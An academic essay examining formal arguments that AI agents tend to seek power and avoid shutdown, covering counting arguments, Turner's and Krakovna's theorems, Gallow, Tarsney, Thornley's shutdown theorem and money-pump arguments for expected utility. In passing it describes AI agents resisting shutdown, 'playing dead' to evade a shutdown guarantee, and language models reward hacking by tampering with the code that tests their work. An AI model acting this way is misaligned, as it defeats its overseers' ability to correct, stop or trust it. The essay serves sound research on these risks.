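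Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent the bad functions, citing an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples. The resulting networks scored almost perfectly on the training examples but below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks were close to it in their internal settings.

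Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of treating all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. Ofer's log of button presses likewise changed the vacuum cleaner's odds by dividing up the endings differently.

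Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had used counting arguments himself, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Many settings compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have far more settings than complicated ones. For example, any number of programs can draw the straight line through a row of points, since one can always add code that does nothing. A count of settings can therefore predict that networks will learn the real pattern in their data. Hubinger said his own arguments had always counted settings.

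In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) didn't see how Hubinger's counting arguments could have been about parameters, since Hubinger agreed that nobody understands parameter space well enough to count over it effectively. Turner also considered the possibility that Hubinger had been relying on the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical scheme that gives more weight to shorter programs, but thought this had even less to do with neural networks than a count of functions.

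Both sides in the dispute over what Hubinger originally meant reject a bare count of functions, but neither can carry out a weighted count, which would be better. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting adds once the possibilities are weighted. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every guess one could make about its bias is wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Another commenter replied that a simple specification leaves more details free to vary, so favouring simple goals is equivalent to counting the ways to produce them. Both views require knowing how much weight to give each possibility.

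The orbit count is even further from the training process than a count of functions. It gives the same weight to a goal that is easy to learn as to one that scatters rewards over arbitrary arrangements of a Pac-Man maze. So the overfitting parallel is a strong objection to the second premise, but it doesn't show that trained systems will accept shutdown. Engineers have had decades to find methods that generalise, and they can check the results in minutes on held-out examples. Checking how a powerful machine would respond to a real attempt to switch it off is harder.

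In a video game experiment, training went wrong in a way that doesn't look like a random draw. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to get the coin. The learned goal was closely related to the one they intended. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to fix the problem.

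### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes the common textbook claim that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward. When a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, the training algorithm adjusts the robot's network to make that action more likely in similar situations. The adjustment strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and those were probably about rubbish and bins. The robot doesn't need to represent reward or want it for this to happen.

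Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If a robot trained to put rubbish away were like this, it would press the button that delivers its reward and leave the rubbish on the floor. He expects most trained agents won't be reward optimisers. A clever robot that wants the rubbish put away can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and then nobody would put the rubbish away.

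Some learning algorithms are proven to reach an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, estimates the value of every state, then repeatedly updates each estimate using the values of the states that can follow, until the estimates settle. If a huge reward lies on the far side of the world, an agent using this algorithm will eventually travel there to get it. But no real machine can learn about every state and action. Turner notes that a machine that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

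A more common argument is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it must produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it didn't produce animals that aim to pass on as many genes as possible. Training that selects for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for going to red things.

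A robot's behaviour may not be optimal even if it follows the rewards. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's rewards are 2 at A, 3 at B and 1 at C, so the optimal policy is to go right and enter B. If the robot happens to enter C on its first few trips to the right, it earns less than it does by going left. Training then strengthens going left, and the robot may never find out about B. It learns to switch itself off, even though this reward function is one of the four for which avoiding shutdown is optimal.

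Turner's argument is, however, less damaging to the theorem than it looks in one respect. A policy can be optimal whatever goes on inside the agent. A robot that cares only about rubbish may earn as much reward as one that cares only about reward, and the theorem makes no distinction between them. But the two robots differ in situations unlike those in training, which could well include someone reaching for the off switch. In those situations the reward function is a poor guide to what a robot will do, and we need to know what it learned to want.

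Turner later limited the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without first building a model of the environment. He never claimed that a reward optimiser was impossible, since some people seem to value reward for its own sake. By 2025 many people thought that language models had proved him wrong by "reward hacking", such as tampering with the code that tests their work. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) admits that he nearly conceded the point, until he remembered that the original essay wasn't about models that game their specifications. Commenting as TurnTrout, he wrote that such a model is trying to pass the tests, which is different from trying to get reward.

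Much of this argument depends on how terms are defined. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) separates two uses of the term. In one, training reinforces unwanted behaviour because a badly designed reward function scores it highly. In the other, a model cheats on a task it was given. A commenter on Turner's 2025 post agreed that models such as OpenAI's o3 probably don't want reward itself, but said they seem to want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended. If so, the third premise may be roughly true of such models in some coding work, even though Turner is right about their motives.

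The worry about shutdown remains even if machines have goals other than reward, because a robot whose goal is to put rubbish away can't do it while switched off. Turner's own argument that agents will leave the reward button alone relies on instrumental convergence, because it assumes that they will protect the goals they already have. Quintin Pope, who discussed the essay with him, remarked that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, so that nobody could use it to change its values.

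### Turner's verdict on his own theorems

In the 2024 essay, Turner called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He had written two papers of them, one on optimal policies and a later one with Tadepalli that extends the results to other kinds of decision-maker. He said he had spent "thousands of hours" proving theorems about power-seeking because of the belief that reinforcement learning creates reward maximisers. This was a large change from his thesis, where he had predicted less than two years earlier that agents would very probably resist correction.

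Turner gave up the second and third premises but didn't withdraw any of the proofs. His reasons, already described, are as good or bad as they would be coming from anyone else. The essay is narrower than its title suggests. It covers language models that learn from large amounts of text and then receive a little reinforcement learning from human feedback, but not systems that people deliberately train to act on their own. When a commenter asked about training AI systems for a very long time, in rich environments, to pursue particular outcomes, Turner agreed that this could be "a very bad idea", though he didn't think it would lead to doom by default.

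### When designers have little control

Thorstad uses the term "designer neutrality" to describe theorems that assume almost nothing about the people who build a system. He argues that such a theorem shows at most that designers should use some judgment. He allows that choosing a good reward function might be very difficult, but he wants an argument for this rather than an assumption.

Suppose the argument succeeds, and 80% of the time training gives the vacuum cleaner a goal that ranks A highest. The other 20% of the time, training fails and scrambles the goal, so that every ordering is equally likely. The robot then avoids shutdown in two-thirds of the failures, or about 13% of the time overall. With ten endings the figure is 18%, and with a million it is just under 20%. The orbit count does show that a robot with a scrambled goal is unlikely to accept shutdown. But once there are more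 than a few endings, the overall risk depends almost entirely on how often training fails, which the theorem does not address.

Some people use counts as a starting point in much the same way. One commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* starts with astronomically long odds against a random superintelligent network being friendly, then treats each stage of training as improving those odds. The essay's author replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces them. The commenter compared a counting argument to noticing that a mole is growing, which is a reason to worry even though only an examination can show whether it is dangerous. The author agreed that counts are some evidence, but thought they should be given less weight the further they are from how developers actually train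 systems.

A failure of training may not resemble a scramble. In the coin game, the system learned a goal close to the intended one. If a cleaning robot's training failed in the same way, the robot might learn the goal of collecting rubbish from the wrong places, or of collecting things that only look like rubbish. It would still need to be switched on to do either, which is a reason to expect it to avoid shutdown. But this is the reason Omohundro gave with his chess-playing robot, and it doesn't depend on how many other goals the cleaning robot might have had.

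## Do later theorems reach trained agents?

The 2021 theorem assumes that agents act optimally and gives every reward function in an orbit the same weight. Training doesn't work like that, and several later results try to drop one of these idealisations. Most of the later power-seeking theorems build on the same model, so Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to them too. But each theorem replaces a different assumption, and some of the replacements are easier to defend than others.

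### Retargetability instead of optimality

In the vacuum cleaner example with three endings, swapping rewards turned every ordering that made the robot switch itself off at A into one that made it stay on. Turner and Tadepalli show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that this kind of argument works as long as the swap redirects the robot, even if the robot doesn't choose the best ending.

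A robot that chooses the worst ending also tends to stay on, because A is the worst under two of the six orderings and B or C is the worst under the other four. Even a robot with no goals can tend to stay on. If it has a dial numbered 1 to 6 and switches itself off only when the dial is at 1, five of the six settings keep it on.

To define retargetability, let θ stand for whatever one can vary, such as a reward function or a dial setting, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure leads to an outcome in the set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ that reverses every decision in favour of A:

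if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ).

If there are n such rearrangements, and no two of them produce the same result, then every orbit contains at least n settings that favour B for each one that favours A. For the robot that chooses the best ending, one can swap A's reward with B's or with C's, so n is 2 and the odds are at least two to one. For the dial, the odds are five to one. Turner and colleagues had left open in 2021 whether a million suitable swaps guarantee a stronger tendency than one, and this result shows that they do.

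Turner and Tadepalli show that many procedures are retargetable, including any that depend only on the expected utilities of the outcomes. A robot that always turns left because of a jammed wheel is not retargetable, since changing its rewards doesn't change which way it turns.

Whether a training process is more like the dial or the jammed wheel depends largely on how well the learner explores. If the vacuum cleaner tries all three endings during training and learns which is best, it stays on under four of the six orderings. If it always ends up at C when it goes right, and so never finds B, it compares A only with C and stays on under three. If it never learns to go right, it switches itself off under all six.

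Turner and Tadepalli make this point with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari exploration game at which learning algorithms long did very poorly because rewards are so rare. They consider rewards for the items the player holds at the end, such as keys and swords. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room under any such reward, so changing the rewards can't make it go elsewhere. A better algorithm might be able to reach three more rooms, where it could pick up a sword as well as the first room's key. If it stays in the first room because keys are worth more than swords, swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for exploration, can probably find its way around the whole level, which would make it even more retargetable.

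This is reasoning about what the algorithms would do, not an experiment. The sword example is also a bit odd, because the player can carry a key and a sword at once. If both have positive value, a perfect player will leave the room regardless of which is worth more, so the swap only matters for a player that would settle for one item.

The theorem's prediction also depends on whether changing the reward redirects the agent's first move or its final outcome. At the start of the game the player has five possible moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. If changing the reward redirects the first move, most reward settings lead to something other than climbing down. If it redirects the final outcome, most settings lead the agent to climb down, because it has to survive to reach most outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning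 a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. They find retargetability over outcomes more worrying, and also more useful in practice.

They expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable, since people want methods that can train a machine for any task. They conclude that once the methods are good enough, "trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world". They admit they are speculating that training gives agents internal goals and that different rewards would produce different goals. One could test some of this in simulation by training the same system under many swapped rewards and checking whether its behaviour follows them. A system that only learns to imitate human writing has no reward to swap, so the argument in this form doesn't apply to it.

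Retargetability is a much more believable assumption than optimality. But the theorem keeps the other idealisation, because it still gives every setting in an orbit the same weight.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address that second idealisation. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function, though not necessarily the one used in training. In every state the agent visited during training, the action it learned to take must be the best one for that goal. The reward functions that meet this condition make up the training-compatible goal set. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the set contains functions that reward getting the coin and functions that reward reaching the end. Both kinds favour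 the same actions on every training level and differ only once somebody moves the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar then assume that the agent's goal is a uniform random draw from this set. They place the agent in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training, and let it either shut down or do something else. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so those rewards can be swapped freely and the goal will still fit the training data. The retargetability theorem therefore applies. If the agent can reach n states that it can then revisit indefinitely, and it discounts the future little enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. That is at least two-thirds for two such states and ten-elevenths for ten.

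Suppose the vacuum cleaner is in a new house with two rooms and an off switch, and γ is 0.9. In this model, unlike the 2021 one, the robot receives the reward for shutdown only once. If it settles in a room, it receives that room's reward at every step, for a discounted total of ten times the reward. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the robot stays on under all six orderings, since even a reward of 3 for shutting down is less than ten times 2. The share of orderings under which it stays on falls to the guaranteed two-thirds only when the rewards are much further apart, such as 1, 2 and 100.

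The result also requires that no reward is negative. If the rewards are −1, −2 and −3, the robot gets a total of at least −3 by shutting down and at most −10 by staying on, so it shuts itself down under all six orderings. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, cite earlier work on a similar agent, which gets zero reward for shutting down and negative reward for everything else, so it shuts down as soon as it can. Adding the same number to every reward can reverse the conclusion here, but it changes nothing in the 2021 model, where every policy collects the extra amount equally often.

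A deeper difficulty is that the new situation shares no states with training, so the fit between goal and training doesn't limit what the agent wants there. The agent's goal is sensible in the old house and random in the new one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists the theorem among the formal results on power-seeking, but describes it as moving the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training, not removing it. The proof also still partly relies on optimality, since it assumes that the agent does whatever is best for the goal it has learned.

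Turner objected to the random draw when Krakovna posted the work online. He had studied a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese, which during training was always in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network tended to head for the top right and sometimes went for the cheese. A random training-compatible goal would hardly ever produce this behavior. For example, one such goal matches the training reward in all the old mazes but rewards only the bottom left square in new ones. Turner had predicted roughly what the network would do, using the theory that training builds motivations out of whatever regularly accompanied the reward. He therefore thought that this informal theory had predicted better than the formal assumption in a fair test. He also said that he regretted his own work on power-seeking and "sometimes fantasize[d]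 about retracting one or both papers".

Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong, and that the goal set can't generally be used to predict how a network will behave in new situations. But she claimed that one can still predict that the agent will avoid shutdown, even if one can't predict much else. She also thought that the motivations Turner described would themselves lead to some power-seeking. Turner granted that an agent with a random compatible goal would tend to avoid shutdown. He also said he still expected instrumental convergence from systems that act on goals, but he denied that the result gave anyone a reason to expect it.

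Another commenter thought Turner was asking too much. They argued that an agent only has to behave as though it were maximising a reward function, just as momentum is conserved even if someone labels the objects with the wrong momentum. Turner replied that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour after the event, but that this doesn't help predict the behaviour beforehand.

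The maze network is good evidence against the assumption of a random draw. Krakovna may still be right about shutdown, but if so, the reason is the one Omohundro gave with his chess-playing robot, not the fraction n/(n + 1).

### Small changes of setting

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna consider an agent that accepts shutdown in situations where people have tested it, and ask whether it will also accept shutdown in a slightly different situation, rather than a wholly unfamiliar one.

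The first result covers agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function. If all such agents shut down within N steps on average in the tested environment, then agents that meet a stricter standard of near-optimality shut down within N + 1 steps on average in any similar enough environment. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. If the vacuum cleaner has a standby mode that looks just like being off, the guarantee fails, however small the difference between standby and off.

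Gunter and colleagues' other result covers fixed policies, including language models. For a language model, the states are numerical encodings of the text it receives, and the actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, it can produce. The authors prove a limit on how quickly the probability of not shutting down can rise as the inputs move away from those in the original setting. The result requires no reward function or goal, so of all these theorems it comes closest to describing systems people use. But it only extends a model's existing safety to inputs similar to the original ones, so it would be of little use for the robot in the new house.

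### Desires drawn at random

Philosophers have mostly set training aside and asked what follows if we know nothing about an agent's goals. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who assigns a value to each way the world might turn out. Gallow treats these values as random. They are independent of one another and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given amount above that average as below it. Sia then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Gallow doesn't believe real systems would get their desires this way, but assumes it to see whether Bostrom's conclusions would follow.

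In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is just as likely to prefer either, even if one of them is survival or a huge supply of computers. The vacuum cleaner had two-to-one odds in favour of staying on because going right led to a further choice. There is no such advantage when each option has fixed consequences.

With three or more options, Sia is somewhat biased towards those that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average, in which very good and very bad outcomes partly cancel out, so a gamble is less likely than a sure thing to be the best or worst option. If the values of all outcomes follow the same bell curve, and two options have certain outcomes while a third is a coin flip between two other outcomes, the coin flip is the best option about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35%. In Gallow's example of three options, the chances are 38%, 33%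 and 29%. He proves that with n options, each has at least a 1/2<sup>n−1</sup> chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three options. The bias is therefore modest with only a few options, and Gallow sees no reason to think that it favours gathering resources. Improving one's own mind may well leave more to chance, since it is hard to know in advance what one will do afterwards.

Sia is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose later between two prizes, or adopt new ones that will make it take the first prize. It will change its desires only if it prefers that outcome to both of the outcomes available if it keeps them. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, Sia prefers to keep its desires two-thirds of the time. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But in *A Timing Problem for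 Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The remaining bias is towards options that allow more choices later. If someone offers Sia ten prizes one at a time, and taking one ends the game, the first prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being the best, so Sia will probably wait. The same arithmetic applies to the vacuum cleaner's fork, so Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues more than his title suggests.

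However, the option that leaves more choices can also be the one that risks death. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with pulling the trigger than with the safe option. So if Sia picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, all else being equal. If it reconsiders at each stage, it still leans towards playing, but less strongly.

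A commenter on an online draft suggested that improving technology early would multiply what Sia could do later, so many more plans would begin with that step. Gallow replied that this would bias Sia towards the step, but that its less predictable results would also bias Sia against it. He had "no idea which of these biases will win out". He thought critics should object to his distribution of desires, but wanted to know which distribution they would use instead.

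Even a strong bias toward an outcome may leave that outcome unlikely. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that the biases give Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe weak support at best, and that we need empirical work to find out which desires AI systems will have.

### Can we rank positions by power?

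Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favorable to the thesis and assumes less about randomness. In his model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to one of at least three outcomes. Its utilities are random, and shuffling them among the outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model rules out no utility function in advance, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't require the utilities to be independent of one another.

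Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. In a choice between a position with more power and one with less, power is:

- weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose more of it;
- strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose more of it;
- absolutely convergent if the agent chooses more of it with probability 1.

The claim has to hold for every distribution of utilities that meets his conditions.

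He defines power by the range of lotteries that an agent can bring about. On the simplest version, one position gives more power than another if the agent can do everything from it that it could do from the other, and more. Power in this sense is strictly convergent. For example, if a vacuum cleaner that stays on can enter B or C or still switch itself off later, two-thirds of random agents prefer to stay on. The other third like being off best but don't mind whether they switch off now or later. If they decide by tossing a coin, half of them also stay on, which makes five-sixths overall.

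An instrumental goal is absolutely convergent if achieving it puts an agent in a better position to pursue any project, as having extra money might. An agent will even take a small risk to get into such a position. Tarsney thinks that survival usually qualifies, with some idealisation, because a living agent can always choose to do nothing, the only option a dead agent has.

These definitions are very demanding, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney therefore also considers cases where one position's options include a relabelled copy of the other's, much as Turner and colleagues do. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger position, and strictly more likely if the copy lies entirely in the interior of the larger range, so that the agent could do a little better in any direction.

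No definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. Tarsney's proof uses an example like this one. Ten films each have one ticket in a hat, and you watch the film whose ticket you draw. Before drawing, you can either remove one film's ticket or give one film two extra tickets. If you like every film but one, it's better to remove the one you hate, because adding tickets still leaves a one in twelve chance of drawing it. If you like only one film, it's better to add tickets, which raises its chance to one in four, while removing another film raises it only to one in nine. Which power is worth more therefore depends on how many of the options you like, and if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we don't know that either. POWER gives every state a number, but only once somebody has chosen a distribution of reward functions.

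Tarsney concludes that the thesis may not be much use for predicting behaviour, except when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power. Whatever its goals, an agent could never do better than to be able to bring about any outcome for certain, and being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive. If future systems have a realistic chance of gaining that much power, most of them will have an incentive to seek it unless they would have to give up a great deal or are already doing very well. If they live among many strong rivals, as people do, we may learn relatively little from the thesis. This partly meets Thorstad's demand for an account of how much power an agent would seek, but it relies on an assumption about how capable the agent is.

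Power in this sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that whoever suggests a topping gets it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. He thinks that when agents want different things and won't give way, gaining power must at least partly involve taking it from others, but he leaves it to future work to say when. He also doesn't argue that real systems will have random goals. An agent might dislike seeking power, for instance, which would rule out absolute convergence.

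### A theorem without random goals

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that needs no distribution over goals. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and that it will try to press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown.

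The theorem relies on six assumptions, most of them familiar conditions on rational preference. One of the others is that the agent doesn't care whether anyone has interfered with the button, only what happens afterwards. Thorstad notes that some natural responses violate this assumption. He gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something foul it found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A machine might similarly prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop.

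Gallow and Tarsney also rely on a condition of this kind, because they assume that a capable agent maximises expected utility. Tarsney mentions one possible justification, that training would weed out any agent open to sure losses, but he is sceptical of it.

| Theorem | Assumption removed | Assumption added | Remaining bridging premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and Tadepalli | The agent acts optimally | Changing the reward, or some other setting, redirects the result | Real training is retargetable towards outcomes that require power, and the settings people choose are typical of their orbits |
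| Krakovna and Kramar | The agent's goal is typical of all reward functions | The goal is a random draw from those that fit its training; no reward is negative; no training state is reachable from the new situation | Real training leaves goals close to random in new situations, and the agent pursues them optimally |
| Gunter and colleagues, on fixed policies | The agent has a reward function or goal | The model accepts shutdown in a known setting, and the new setting is similar | Tests show correctly that the model accepts shutdown, and its inputs in use stay close to those in the tests |
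| Gallow | The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards | The agent maximises expected utility, with random and independent desires | Real desires resemble random ones, and we can tell which real options leave less to chance or allow more choices |
| Tarsney | Desires are independent of one another | The agent maximises expected utility, and the distribution of utilities treats all outcomes alike | Training doesn't turn agents against power, and real options differ in a kind of power that we can rank |
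| Thornley | Goals are random | The agent's preferences meet six conditions, including indifference to interference with the button | A real agent's preferences meet the conditions, and it prefers what happens if it stays on |

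## Is there a theorem that unexploitable agents maximise expected utility?

The usual reason for assuming, as Gallow and Tarsney do, that a capable agent maximises expected utility is the coherence argument:

1. There are theorems showing that any agent that is not an expected utility maximiser is liable, in at least some situations, to pursue a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
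3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI systems will be expected utility maximisers.

A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, paying a dollar for a ticket you could have had for free is a dominated strategy. A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together amount to a dominated strategy. The claim that unexploitable agents would also have goals and seek power requires a further step.

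The first premise should be easy to check by looking up the theorems. Thornley, writing as EJT, did so in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and found that none of the results people cite supports it.

### What the cited theorems prove

The best-known candidate is a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries and has four axioms:

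- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third lottery Z instead.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

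An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can give every outcome ω a utility u(ω) such that lottery L is at least as good as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω)

Here L(ω) is the probability of ω in lottery L, so each side is an expected utility.

The utilities in the earlier umbrella example come from how the agent compares outcomes with gambles. The best outcome has utility 10 and the worst has utility 0. "Dry with an umbrella" has utility 8 if the agent considers it exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. Completeness ensures that the agent can compare the umbrella with every such gamble, and Continuity ensures that some chance between 0% and 100% makes the two equally good. Independence lets us replace the umbrella with that gamble inside a larger lottery, and Transitivity lets us chain the comparisons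 together.

Trades, bets and losses do not come into it. The theorem is a representation theorem, which converts one description of an agent's preferences into another. The other results that people cite as coherence theorems also fall short of the first premise:

| Result | What it proves | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem | An agent whose preferences meet certain axioms acts as if it had both probabilities and utilities | Completeness is one of the axioms, and losses play no part |
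| Dutch book results | Some set of bets guarantees an agent a loss if and only if its degrees of belief, or its way of updating them, break the rules of probability | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Neither preferences nor losses play any part |
| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

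As an example of a Dutch book, suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. They will think 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and also for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend £1.20 and are certain to get back only £1. Making the two probabilities add up to 100% would prevent this loss, but they might still be unable to compare some of the things they might want.

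The complete class theorem comes closest, because it does concern dominated strategies. Suppose that taking a sound umbrella has utility 8 whatever the weather, taking none has utility 0 in rain and 10 otherwise, and taking a leaky one has utility 5 in rain and 8 otherwise. The sound umbrella dominates the leaky one. The sound umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above 20%, and no umbrella is best if it is below. The proof treats each policy as a point, with one coordinate for each kind of weather. It then draws a line separating the available points from any that would be better, and the line's slope gives the probabilities. But the coordinates are utilities, so the agent must have them already. As Thornley replied to a critic, without Completeness there is no single utility function, so the proof can't plot the points or draw the line that gives the probabilities.

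### What trading around a cycle supports

Levine still taught the inference in September 2026, in the survey written to invite mathematicians to work on AI safety. After presenting von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as a coherence theorem, Levine asks why we should expect agents to act as if they maximised expected utility. One answer is that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade around a cycle and end up poorer, so competition may select for agents we can model as maximisers.

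Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates such a cycle with a job offer in 1955. You prefer a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But you also prefer the assistant professorship to the full professorship. If you start with the full professorship and pay the dean $20 for each of three swaps, you end up, like Omohundro's traveller, back where you started, and you are $60 poorer.

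Someone who knew the dean's plan could refuse some of these swaps, so Gustafsson also constructs a version that works on people who plan ahead. In this example, the dean would make up to three offers, stopping when you accept one. The first is to keep the full professorship for $20, the second is to swap it for the associate post, and the third is to swap it for the assistant post. You reason from the last choice back to the first, which is called backward induction. You would accept the third offer, since you prefer the assistant post to the full professorship. Knowing this, you would accept the second, since you prefer the associate post to the assistant one. You would therefore pay the $20 at the start, provided you prefer the full professorship to the associate post by more than $20. If you had refused all three offers, you would have kept the professorship for free.

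These are good reasons to avoid cycles, but Transitivity requires more than that. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, violates it without a cycle. Levine's example also doesn't support the other three axioms. Gustafsson offers separate money pumps for Completeness and Independence, but for Continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump. An agent that violates Continuity might pay a penny to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, however tiny. This may be strange, but it isn't a certain loss, because the penny buys a lower risk.

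Omohundro made a similar mistake in 2007, when he tried to derive the expected utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Thornley points out that Omohundro overlooked Completeness, and so took the absence of cycles to mean that the agent could rank everything. Omohundro also overlooked Continuity. He described part of his argument as a simpler variant of a 1987 paper by Green, but Green had assumed every axiom except Independence.

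Levine's other reason for expecting agents to maximise something is that reinforcement learning gives them an explicit objective. This reason doesn't depend on any of these theorems, but Levine cites Turner for the point that agents often don't adopt the objective as their own.

### Preferences with gaps

You can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them, so completeness isn't true by definition, though it can seem to be. Thornley shows the difference by making one of the options slightly better. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to either makes you prefer it. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not make you prefer it. In that case, you have a preferential gap between them.

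No single utility function fits these preferences. The album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg with a dollar, but you prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. Several utility functions together can describe your preferences, with some ranking the egg higher and others the album. You prefer one option to another only when all of them rank it higher.

An agent that has to choose something can still have a gap in its preferences. It might choose between the egg and the album by tossing a coin, just as an indifferent agent might. But if someone added a dollar to the egg, the indifferent agent would take the egg, while the agent with the gap would still toss the coin.

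Gaps in an agent's preferences are a problem for the whole project of deriving the axioms from money pumps, because Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness. Gustafsson thinks a finite mind can satisfy Completeness. Just as a calculator can add any two numbers it is given without storing every sum, an agent needs only a method for ranking options when it compares them. Even so, a commenter on Thornley's essay suggested that an intelligent system might tolerate gaps because ranking everything would take too much computation, or might pick them up by imitating people.

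### The money pump for Completeness

In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against agents with gaps in their preferences, and Gustafsson analyses it in detail. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg with a dollar less in your pocket. You prefer A to A−, but you have no preference between A and B, or between A− and B.

1. You have A, and someone offers you B for it. You don't prefer A to B, so you may accept.
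2. They then offer you A− for B. You don't prefer B to A−, so you may accept again.

If you accept both trades, you end up with the egg and a dollar poorer, although you could have kept the egg for nothing. But your preferences didn't require you to accept. Gustafsson calls a money pump like this "non-forcing" and considers it a poor way to make money, since you might stop after the first trade and leave the exploiter with an egg instead of an album.

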